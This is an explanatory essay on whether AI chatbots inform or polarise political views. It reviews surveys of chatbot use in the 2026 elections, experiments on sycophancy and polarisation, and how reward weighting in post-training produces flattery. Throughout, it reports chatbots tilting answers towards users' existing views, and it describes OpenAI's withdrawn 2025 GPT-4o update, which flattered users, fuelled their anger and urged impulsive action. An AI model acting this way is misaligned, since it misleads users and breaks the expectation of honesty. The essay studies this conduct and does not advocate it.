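# How company design choices, usage rules and law could decide whether AI advisers inform political beliefs or polarise them

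## What would it mean for AI to enlighten or polarise, and who controls which it does?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in a vast body of writing. People use them for recipes, computer code, job applications and, increasingly, politics. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of US adults used a chatbot in February 2026 and 42% used one to search for information. These general-purpose chatbots act as AI advisers when people ask them about a candidate, a policy or a vote. Some observers expect AI advisers to correct misconceptions and reduce hostility. Others expect them to give users better arguments for what they already think, and still others expect little change because most people rarely ask them about politics. Much depends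 on how companies build the advisers and what governments require of them.

For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy asked ChatGPT questions in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, including "How have the tariffs affected the country?" Suppose a user asks this and adds that she thinks the tariffs have been a success. The chatbot could agree with her, list factories that have announced expansions, and mention higher prices in passing. Or it could give the employment and price figures side by side, point out that announcing an expansion does not yet create jobs, and say what result would count against her view. Every sentence in both answers might be true. If her neighbour, who dislikes the tariffs, then asked the same chatbot, the agreeable answer would start with prices and mention the factories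 last, so each of them would end up with more arguments for the view they already held.

Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency of a model to agree with users, flatter them or favour their views. Agreement alone does not prove sycophancy, since the user may be right. A fair test keeps the question and the evidence the same, changes only the user's stated opinion, and checks whether the substance of the answer changes. A chatbot with a fixed left-wing bias would pull both neighbours in the same direction, whereas a sycophantic one would push them apart. Tailoring an answer to a fact about the user, such as using her address to find the right ballot, is not sycophancy because it does not depend on her opinions.

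NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigration. He called the chatbot "a people pleaser", but it did not simply flatter him on immigration. It summarised the Republican senator's record and said that it had avoided assigning her opponent standard Democratic positions without evidence. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces the user's existing lean: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

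### Four outcomes that can move separately

Researchers who study political opinion measure at least four things, and a conversation can improve one while worsening another, so "enlighten" and "polarise" are not opposite ends of a single scale.

Factual accuracy is the match between a person's beliefs and the evidence. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured it in experiments with 2,858 people. Participants rated their agreement with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the claims again. Accuracy goes up when agreement with the true claims rises and agreement with the false ones falls. The method works only for claims with a settled answer, so it can't be used to grade someone's view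 of how many immigrants a country should admit.

The accuracy of a user's beliefs is also distinct from the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, and estimates of the latter depend heavily on what counts as a mistake. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who found that chatbots answered most questions about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote correctly about 92 to 95% of the time, but were less accurate in Spanish. Forum AI, a firm that has experts grade chatbot responses, found flaws in 90% of answers about the midterms, according to Anchor Change's newsletter post *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, whose author is one of those experts. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Forum AI asked about news and current events and counted a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled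 outlet as a flaw, as well as factual errors.

Attitude extremity is the distance between a person's position on an issue and the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, positions of 20 and 80 both have an extremity of 30. The distance between the parties is the difference between the average positions of Democrats and Republicans on an issue. People who began on opposite sides converge if they end up closer together and diverge if they end up further apart. Extremity and distance often rise together, but they need not. For example, if talking to a chatbot moves a typical Democrat from 80 to 90 and a typical Republican from 60 to 85, both have become more extreme, but the gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 5.

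Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other one. Someone who rates her own party at 85 degrees on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer" and the other party at 25 has a gap of 60. This gap can narrow without any change in people's policy opinions. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas around the 2024 election. Those who used the voter-guide chatbot reported more positive feelings towards supporters of the opposing party. This is evidence of lower affective polarisation, provided that their warmth towards their own side did not rise just as much, but it does not show whether their views on issues such as taxes or abortion changed.

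Accuracy and moderation can conflict. Foreign aid is a simple example. Aid has for many years taken up around 1% of the US federal budget, but many Americans guess far higher. A Democrat might think the share is 20% and rate her support for aid at 65 out of 100. If a chatbot corrects the figure, she might decide that such a small programme is a bargain and move to 85. She would then be more accurate and more partisan. Conversely, a supporter at 85 who knew the correct figure might drop to 65 after a faulty chatbot told him that aid takes up a fifth of the budget. He would be more moderate but less accurate, and a researcher who measured only moderation would record the conversation as a success.

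Which outcome deserves priority is partly a question of values. The case for accuracy is the strongest, since few people would defend being wrong. The case against extremity is weaker because extreme views can be right. An American who wanted to abolish slavery in 1850 held an extreme position by the standards of the day. Those who worry most about affective polarisation usually fear that people who despise the other side will stop accepting its victories. A company that promises to make its chatbot "good for democracy" has to decide which of these goals it means, because a design that serves one may do nothing for the others.

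### Who can change the answer

Between the tariff question and the reply lie several points at which somebody can change what the user reads.

The earliest is the training data, the text from which the model learns most of what it can produce about trade, prices and parties. The developer chooses this text, but publishers have some influence because they can license their articles or block the programs that collect them. Changes to the data reach users only after the developer trains a new model or further trains an existing one, which usually takes months.

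In the next stage, post-training, human or AI raters compare possible answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The developer writes the raters' instructions and decides how much weight their ratings carry. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, training can make the model sycophantic without anyone intending it. A new round of post-training typically takes weeks.

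Many developers also publish a document setting out how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Company staff decide its defaults, which apply when nobody has asked for anything different. These could include whether the model compares named candidates, or answers someone who asks which candidate fits her values. Anchor Change describes the dilemma that a company is paternalistic if it refuses too many such requests, but risks influencing elections if it permits everything. Staff can rewrite the document in an afternoon, but nothing changes for users until staff train the model on the new wording or add it to the model's instructions.

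Those instructions are the system prompt, which the operator gives the model before the user's first message. The operator may be the developer, running its own app, or another business with a product built on the model. An operator can edit a system prompt in minutes, and the change applies from the next conversation without retraining. Users normally do not see the prompt. The Center for Information Technology Policy points out that outside auditors often miss it too, because they tend to query models through a programming interface, which bypasses the commercial app's standing instructions, tools and memory.

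For a question about current events, the model may also search the web and base its answer on the pages it finds. The company decides when the model searches and which sources to favour. It can adjust a search setting in days, but a data-sharing contract takes longer. OpenAI and Anthropic both have arrangements with Democracy Works, a non-profit that supplies voting information, for questions about registration and polling places. OpenAI also arranged to show live vote counts from the Associated Press. These deals cover only procedure. For harder questions about candidates and policies, the models still rely on the open web, where outsiders have influence. Large news organisations have blocked AI companies' software from reading their sites, so searches rely more on the sites that remain open. In the Forum AI evaluation, about 15% of responses cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet,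 rising to 35% on foreign policy. States United, a US elections organisation, examined nearly 1,000 AI responses from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that the platforms directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time.

Memory is the one feature that users can immediately turn off themselves, although OpenAI sets the default. ChatGPT tailors its replies using details from earlier conversations, including some that the user never asked it to keep. Even with memory off, the model can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and usage data.

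Product design and revenue shape all these other choices. Executives decide whether a chatbot earns money from subscriptions, business customers or advertising, and whether staff judge a new version by how well it informs people or by how often they come back. These decisions create the commercial pressure to tell people what they want to hear, which takes effect in post-training and in the design of the app. A business model takes quarters or years to change.

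Usage policies govern how customers use a model more than how it answers. A company may, for instance, forbid political campaigns from using its model to canvass voters automatically. It can publish such a rule overnight, but enforcing it means detecting violations among millions of conversations. The rule wouldn't change the reply to the woman asking about tariffs, but it would limit who else may use the model to reach her.

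Law is the last and slowest form of control. Legislatures can forbid or require certain practices, agencies and courts interpret the rules, and governments can attach conditions to the AI systems they buy, which tends to be quicker than passing a statute. Bode and Groome report that the United States has no federal law on the use of AI in elections, and that Lia Merivaki, a professor of government, has advised state and local authorities to write their own rules. Law is also hard to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Once someone has a copy, the original developer's system prompt and usage policy have little practical effect on it.

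The quickest of these controls are therefore the least visible, and the only one citizens vote on takes years. An ordinary user can rarely tell which of them is affecting an answer. Johnson reminded ChatGPT that it had earlier refused to discuss politics with him. In September it offered to compare candidates by his criteria, but added that it should not tell him how to vote. The difference could be due to a newer model, a revised specification, an edited system prompt or a different phrasing of his request. It could also be due to chance, since ChatGPT does not give exactly the same answer twice.

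### How many people ask AI about politics

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center in mid-October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. A local news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), gives the figure as 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older ones. It also reports that, of those who used chatbots this way, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is roughly 3% of all adults.

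Other surveys give much larger numbers. The Center for Information Technology Policy puts the range at 8% to 40% of US adults "depending on how you ask", taking the upper figure from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center. The breadth of the question probably explains much of the gap. Pew asked about a particular election, in the present tense, about two weeks before polling day, so its figure leaves out anyone who consulted a chatbot in the final days or asked about politics in other contexts. When Verasight asked more broadly about using chatbots to learn about politics, in *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of 1,000 adults said they never did. That leaves about 44%, close to the NCoC and Carter Center figure.

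Estimates also depend on how often people must use chatbots to be counted. In August 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 2% of adults often got news from chatbots, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. An analyst could honestly report that as 9% or, by including those who rarely did, as 25%. Some polls measure plans instead of use. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a May 2026 Caucus AI survey of people recruited through online advertisements and text messages, found that 15% of registered voters expected to seek political information from chatbots.

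Wording does not explain everything, however. In the spring of 2026, Anchor Change and the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, asked whether people had ever used AI to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. Such a broad question should have produced a high number, but only 9% said yes. The sample may be part of the reason. Anchor Change's *Replay AI Voters and the 2026 Midterms* describes it as 1,010 likely voters, who tend to be older than the general population, and older people use chatbots less. It is reasonable to infer that about one in ten American adults used a chatbot for the 2026 elections. The share who have ever asked one a political question is larger, perhaps much larger, and less certain. In Britain, AISI found that 13% of eligible voters, or 32% of chatbot users, had used chatbots to seek information relevant to their choice around the 2024 general election.

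Records of actual conversations don't depend on what people remember or admit. Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined queries to Grok and donated ChatGPT conversations, and Bode and Groome report that between 5 and 18% of the queries were political. Users asked for facts, such as the date of an election, far more often than for judgements, such as whom to support. The percentages are shares of queries, not of people, and people who donate their conversations may not resemble other users.

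All these figures leave out people who meet an AI answer without seeking one. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see them at least sometimes, up from 65% a year earlier. People who see a summary may not read it, and most searches have nothing to do with politics. But in a May 2026 poll, 62% of voters planned to use Google to learn about candidates, and a voter who reads an AI summary about a candidate there may well tell a pollster that she has never asked AI about an election.

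## Do today's chatbots pull political views together or push them apart?

The philosopher Dan Williams makes the hopeful case that chatbots draw political views together in his March 2026 essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". Social media, he argues, shifted influence from experts and established gatekeepers to the general public, and language models are now shifting it back. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him describing the models as "a technocratising force".

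Williams argues that AI companies have different incentives from social media platforms. Platforms compete for attention, which divisive posts attract. AI companies compete to sell expert-level help, and a chatbot that gave partisan or false answers would be less useful to customers and create legal and reputational risks. He also thinks people may accept expert opinion more readily from a chatbot than from an expert. In a passage quoted in From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a critical blog post, he writes that experts often seem condescending when they try to educate the public, whereas a chatbot delivers the same content without threatening anyone's status. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya reports that he compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, which would have gathered facts and explained them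 to citizens. Hvylya also reports that he builds on the writer Dylan Matthews's idea that the technology brings people's pictures of reality closer together.

Williams accepts that sycophancy and personalisation will bias some answers, but claims that chatbots will still be more reliable than the media people would otherwise use. Examples of flattery do not refute this unless they show that the flattery makes chatbots worse than a partisan television channel or a TikTok feed. His step from reliable answers to convergence is weaker, because a chatbot can tell two neighbours only true things about tariffs and still give each of them the facts that suit her. Roper also doubts that chatbots are reliable, because the models learn from text that contains the public's prejudices and because a few companies control them.

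### A simulation that could hardly fail to converge

Later the same month John Burn-Murdoch, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, tried to measure the effect. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that he used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. The fullest account of his method comes from a hostile review by the technologist James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play the part of users. He told half of them what to believe, based on the survey, and had them all discuss political subjects with the leading chatbots. He then calculated where each simulated user ended up:

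new position = 0.8 × original position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

He found that every chatbot drew users away from the extremes. Grok pulled them towards the centre-right, while ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines. Believers in these theories are over-represented among people who post on social media.

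The first of these findings depends heavily on the formula. Take two users at 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale, and a chatbot that takes position 50 with both. They end at 26 and 74, so the gap falls from 60 to 48. If the chatbot takes position 90 with both, they end at 34 and 82, and the gap is again 48. Any chatbot that gives everyone the same answer will shrink every gap by a fifth, however extreme that answer is. The gap can widen only if the chatbot's answers to the two users are further apart than the users themselves, for example at 10 and 90. A chatbot could therefore be quite sycophantic, shifting its answer a long way towards each user, and the calculation would still show convergence.

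The simulation measured where the chatbots stand relative to the public. That is useful, but it doesn't show how far a real person would move, if at all. Rosen-Birch points out that Burn-Murdoch took the 20% weight from a study of models that researchers had instructed to persuade people, which is not what a chatbot normally does when someone asks about tax policy. A simulated user also cannot lose interest, distrust the company or decide not to ask. The position of the centre is also disputed. From Arse to Elbow argues, after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, that the survey questions were chosen to separate Democrats from Republicans, and that the "far left" end of the scale was roughly where Barack Obama stood. If so, some of what Burn-Murdoch counted as moderation was movement away from a mainstream Democratic position.

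### Flattering advice that narrowed the gap

The largest test of sycophantic advice on real people concerns decisions more than politics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited about 1,500 US adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decision problems from a set of 30. In one problem, the participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenters double whatever she sends, but it has a 10% chance of getting lost. She first says whether she is leaning towards sending little or a substantial amount. The experimenters then randomly assign her to decide alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The chat lasts up to four minutes and opens with a ready-made message, which she can edit, describing the problem and which way she is leaning.

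Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people who had at first leaned in opposite directions. If the gap was wider among people who had used a chatbot than among those who had decided alone, the chatbot had caused divergence. People often drift back from a first impression when they think again, and comparing the two groups removes the effect of that drift.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the various choices and had another language model mark which ones came up in each of some 10,000 conversations. Human raters marked a sample similarly. About 62% of the considerations the chatbot mentioned supported the user's leaning. The cleanest evidence comes from its replies to the ready-made opening messages, because nothing else the user wrote could have influenced them. A consideration was 23 percentage points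 more likely to appear in those replies when the message leaned towards the side it supported.

Yet the chatbot brought people closer together. Among those who decided alone, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations (SD) apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved one group down by 0.11 SD and the other up by 0.10 SD, which narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. The effect was small by the usual standards, but the estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, although only ten of these were at least marginally significant. The only marginally significant divergence was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. The chatbot also made people 0.12 SD more accurate on problems with a correct answer.

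Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% then wrongly predicted that it would push people apart, and only 10% expected convergence as large as the experiment found. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which probably made the specialists more pessimistic.

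If users had taken each argument at face value and given them equal weight, a balance of 62 to 38 in favour of their own view should have driven them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to flatter them, and that they correct for it. For example, an adviser's honest estimate might be 50, but it shades this by 10 points towards what the listener already thinks. A listener who leans high hears 60 and one who leans low hears 40. If both know about the habit, they correct back to 50 and converge. If the adviser starts shading by 20 points without their noticing, they still correct by only 10 and arrive at 60 and 40. A listener who does not know about the habit makes no correction.

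Two findings fit this account. People who used AI at least weekly, and so had more chance to learn its habits, converged more than those who used it less. And the chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, which gave 77% supporting arguments, lost almost all of the effect, narrowing the gap by a statistically insignificant 0.03 SD. But it did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone. The account is still a conjecture, because nobody measured how much flattery the participants expected. Other evidence for the role of information is correlational. Convergence was greater in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts, and the share of supporting arguments predicted the outcome better than how flattering the tone was.

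Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chatbots as of September 2026. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, all were less sycophantic than the exaggerated version, and there was no upward trend after 2024. This is good evidence about first replies to a stranger, but it does not cover long conversations or chatbots with months of a user's political opinions in memory.

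Users did not prefer more flattery either. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, a borderline statistically significant difference. Their preference for the newer underlying model, GPT-5.2, over GPT-4o was several times stronger. Conlon and Schwardmann infer that companies may already supply about as much validation as people want. That inference holds for someone who has a few minutes to solve a problem, often with money at stake, but a person who talks to a chatbot every evening about a government she detests might want something else.

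The largest uncertainty is how much of this applies to politics. Only one of the 30 tasks asked about public policy. Participants rated their support for a hypothetical measure that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. A few other tasks resembled political decisions. In one, participants could pay 30 cents to vote for a policy worth $2 to them, against two computerised voters who voted at random. In another, they decided how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. None of the tasks involved a party, a politician or a live dispute. A participant who guesses a tax bill wrongly loses her bonus, but a voter who is wrong about tariffs loses nothing she would notice and may lose friends if she changes her mind. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves suggest that sycophancy could do more harm where identity is involved. They cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues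 on four polarised political issues, in which standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes but deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did.

### Better informed, but no closer to the other party

The UK AI Security Institute ran trials in which people rated true and false political claims before and after researching them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* that 1,147 UK residents in the first trial used either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Research by either method raised belief in true claims and lowered belief in false ones, by a combined 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 on the same scale, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That range extends on both sides beyond the band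 the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so they found no sign of a difference but cannot exclude a small one. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

In the second trial, 1,711 people used GPT-4o with its normal instructions, instructions to argue for a randomly chosen side, or instructions to support whatever the user already believed. The instructions made no detectable difference to what people learned. This is reassuring about sycophancy's effect on factual knowledge, but the result may hold only because the participants were looking things up. Whether crime has risen is a narrower question than whether the government is soft on crime, so it leaves a sycophantic model less room to choose which facts to present.

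The trials provide much less evidence about polarisation. Researching issues moved participants' opinions in a progressive direction on average, by the same amount with chatbots as with search, but the average can shift without changing the distance between left and right. Luettgau and colleagues also found no difference in "extremism" between chatbots and search. Their measure counted people who crossed the midpoint, so it would have missed a participant who went from mild to fierce opposition to immigration. The chatbots were also older models, most without web access.

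Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) looked directly at the distance between the parties in *DeliberationBench*. They wanted a standard for judging whether a chatbot influences people in a good way, and chose the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers draw a random sample of citizens and ask their opinions on a set of proposals. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree with them, question experts from competing sides, and give their opinions again. The standard is attractive because people who disagree about which views the public should hold may still agree that this is a fair way to reach them.

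Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half the topics concerned tax, benefits, climate, energy and voting rules, and the other half concerned how AI chatbots should behave. They assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss one topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. A quarter of the participants talked to the model about travel instead, to separate the effect of discussing policy from the effect of using a chatbot. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of those participants said their views had changed.

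Average opinion on each proposal generally moved in the same direction after the chats as it had in the deliberative polls. This match did not appear among people who had talked about travel. On the political proposals, the polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chats, the gap was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the chats, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group.

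These findings are compatible. Suppose Democrats average 7 and Republicans 4 on a proposal to expand solar power, and a chatbot moves both up by half a point. Average opinion has shifted towards support, as it might in a deliberative poll, but the parties are still three points apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain why the gap did not shrink, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that participants in the polls met members of the other party and spent far longer on the subject than people who had a ten-minute conversation with software. The comparison also involves different people in different years, and the researchers had not planned the analysis of the partisan gap in advance.

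### What happened when people used chatbots to write

The most pessimistic finding comes from Reddit, an online discussion platform. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 6.9 million posts and comments in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier to allow for seasonal patterns.

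Wang and colleagues placed each comment on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by matching its phrases to those that Democrats and Republicans had used in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counts as Democratic and "illegal immigrants" as Republican. After ChatGPT's release, commenters who had previously leaned liberal shifted by about 0.003 in the liberal direction, and those who had leaned conservative shifted by about the same amount in the conservative direction. Most comments score very close to zero, so Wang and colleagues calculate that even this small shift was enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its own side. The comments also became slightly less toxic and less hostile.

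Wang and colleagues attribute the divergence to a form of sycophancy. They found that replies that seemed AI-assisted moved towards the position of whatever they were replying to. This softened disagreement when a liberal replied to a conservative, but reinforced the shared view when a liberal replied to another liberal. The reinforcement was stronger, so the forum as a whole became more divided. The divergence was concentrated among people who commented less often, whose writing also changed most in ways that suggest AI use.

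The study's weak point is how it identifies AI-assisted comments. Nobody knows which commenters used ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues relied on clues such as length, predictability and the score from an automated detector. The detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human, even though three of the four periods in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. They then labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted. People must have written many of those without any help, so the apparent effects of AI-assisted replies may partly be the effects of long, formal replies. The before-and-after comparison is more reliable because it does not use these labels. When Wang and colleagues moved the starting date earlier, including to three weeks before the release, they found no similar polarisation.

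The improvement in tone is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. It was clearest among the most active users, who showed few signs of using ChatGPT, and it appeared even in comments that the detector classed as human. Wang and colleagues think that polite AI-assisted comments may have changed the forum's norms, but something unrelated to AI might also have calmed the discussion. Politer comments also don't prove that affective polarisation in the usual sense fell, since people can loathe the other party and still write politely. Wang and colleagues similarly caution that the study measures the ideology people expressed in their posts, and their beliefs may not have changed.

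### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what people were using the chatbot for. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants wanted to make a good decision and often stood to earn money from it. The British participants had been told to find out what was true. A Reddit user who asks ChatGPT for a reply to a post already knows which side she is on and wants help making her case. An argument against her position would help someone who was still deciding, but it wouldn't help her write the reply. The same model could therefore bring two undecided voters' views closer together and later push their public statements further apart.

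The choice of groups also affects the result. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned in opposite directions on a particular problem, while Hewitt and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans. Opponents and supporters of a proposal can move closer together within each party while the party averages stay the same. This cannot be the whole explanation, because such convergence should have reduced the overall spread of opinion, which did not fall. The subject probably explains more of the difference. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had never thought about how many units a hypothetical firm should produce, so their first leanings were tentative and a few facts could shift them. Many Americans, however, have held opinions about fossil fuels for years and know their party's position.

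Each study also compared the chatbot with something different, so their results do not conflict. Deciding with a chatbot was better than deciding alone and about as good as searching the web, but it did less than a deliberative poll to bring the parties together. Few voters will ever attend a deliberative poll, so web search and social media are the right comparisons for judging whether AI will improve on the present. By that standard, the experiments support the modest part of Williams's argument, that people who consult ordinary chatbots to learn something do learn it, despite the flattery in current products. They do not support his larger hope of convergence. The good evidence for that so far comes from tasks in which almost nobody had a political side to defend, and where researchers measured the gap between parties after a chat, it had not changed.

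The experiments have also failed to support fears that chatbots make users' views more and more extreme. A chatbot lost its moderating effect on decisions only when it was much more sycophantic than any of the 102 others, and even then it did not polarise users on average. But participants in all these experiments spent about an hour at most with the chatbot, and each conversation started afresh. Users who correct for the amount of flattery they are used to would be vulnerable if a company increased it, or if the chatbot learned which flattery works on them.

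### Is agreement with experts the same as enlightenment?

The blog From Arse to Elbow argues that if chatbots brought the public closer to expert opinion, this would not necessarily be progress. Some fringe opinions turn out to be right, and a model that repeats conventional wisdom will also repeat the experts' mistakes. The blog also argues that "moderate" is a political label that centrists use to dismiss views they dislike as unacceptable.

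Part of this objection is correct. Burn-Murdoch treats expert consensus and the political centre as the same thing, but they often differ. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, so a position halfway between theirs and that of people who deny it is less accurate. From Arse to Elbow argues that the press undermined this scientific consensus by giving sceptics equal time in the name of balance. To avoid misleading people, a chatbot will sometimes have to side with one party instead of taking the middle position.

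The objection is weaker against experts on matters of fact. Experts make mistakes, but a layperson seldom has a better way of finding out whether a vaccine causes autism, and most fringe theories prove wrong. The objection is stronger on questions of values. In the task about incomes and inflation, an economist could estimate what 10% inflation would do to savings and wages, but could not say whether an extra $5,000 a year is worth it. A pensioner living on savings and a young couple with a large mortgage have good reasons to answer differently, and if a chatbot brought their answers together, it might have talked one of them out of a sound judgement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident in their decisions on such subjective tasks, but flattery would also make people more confident, so only the tasks with correct answers show that people's judgement improved.

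When people all consult the same source, they can also pick up the same mistakes. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out in the average, but shared ones do not. Suppose, using Burn-Murdoch's formula again, that the public's average estimate of some quantity is exactly right while the chatbots are all 10 points too high. If each person gives the chatbot a weight of 20%, the average ends up 2 points too high, however many people ask. Hewitt and colleagues found that six models from six companies influenced people in much the same way. They find this encouraging because it suggests that no single company's model has an unusual influence, but it also means that consulting a second chatbot may offer less of a check than it seems to.

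Their answer to the problem is to judge how people reach their views rather than which views they reach, so they compared chatbots with deliberative polls instead of with experts or the political centre. They acknowledge that this standard has limits. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, opinions from a 2019 poll go out of date, and a chatbot might sometimes improve on the poll by supplying a fact that the participants never heard. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a post for the Cosmos Institute, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt also warn that a model could move people in the same direction as a poll by using faulty arguments or telling half the story. They recommend combining the comparison with tests of whether people's beliefs become more accurate and whether the model represents opposing views fairly.

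A more radical criticism is that deliberation is the wrong model of democracy. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on deliberation and on assemblies chosen by lot. It proposes studying instead how AI might reshape lasting publics, the groups through which people act together. An experiment that records individuals' opinions before and after a chat would miss such changes. For instance, members of a tenants' association might get better answers about housing law from a chatbot than from one another, and stop coming to the meetings where they decided what to do about their landlord.

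## Why would a company's chatbot tell people what they want to hear?

Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models. Developers do not ask for this, and OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages it. The most likely cause is post-training, when developers train models partly on what people approve of, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

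OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this training works. The company starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then gives the model a prompt, scores its answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Staff decide how much each signal counts.

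An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose the user who thinks the tariffs have been a success asks how they have affected the country. A grader who checks for accuracy and completeness gives a balanced answer 8 out of 10 and an agreeable one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If the grader's marks make up 80% of the total, the balanced answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 60%, the agreeable answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The agreeable answer comes out ahead once the grader's share falls below two-thirds, and staff would not know that threshold in advance.

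Users also rate answers too early, usually just after reading them. A programmer who approves of faulty code finds out when she runs it and can go back and complain, but someone who approves of a one-sided account of tariffs may never learn that it was one-sided. Approval is therefore a particularly poor guide to the quality of political answers.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and they edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's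 chief executive, had called the model "too sycophantic and annoying". ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

The update combined several changes, some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. This explanation is plausible, but it is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and OpenAI gave no results from removing the changes one at a time.

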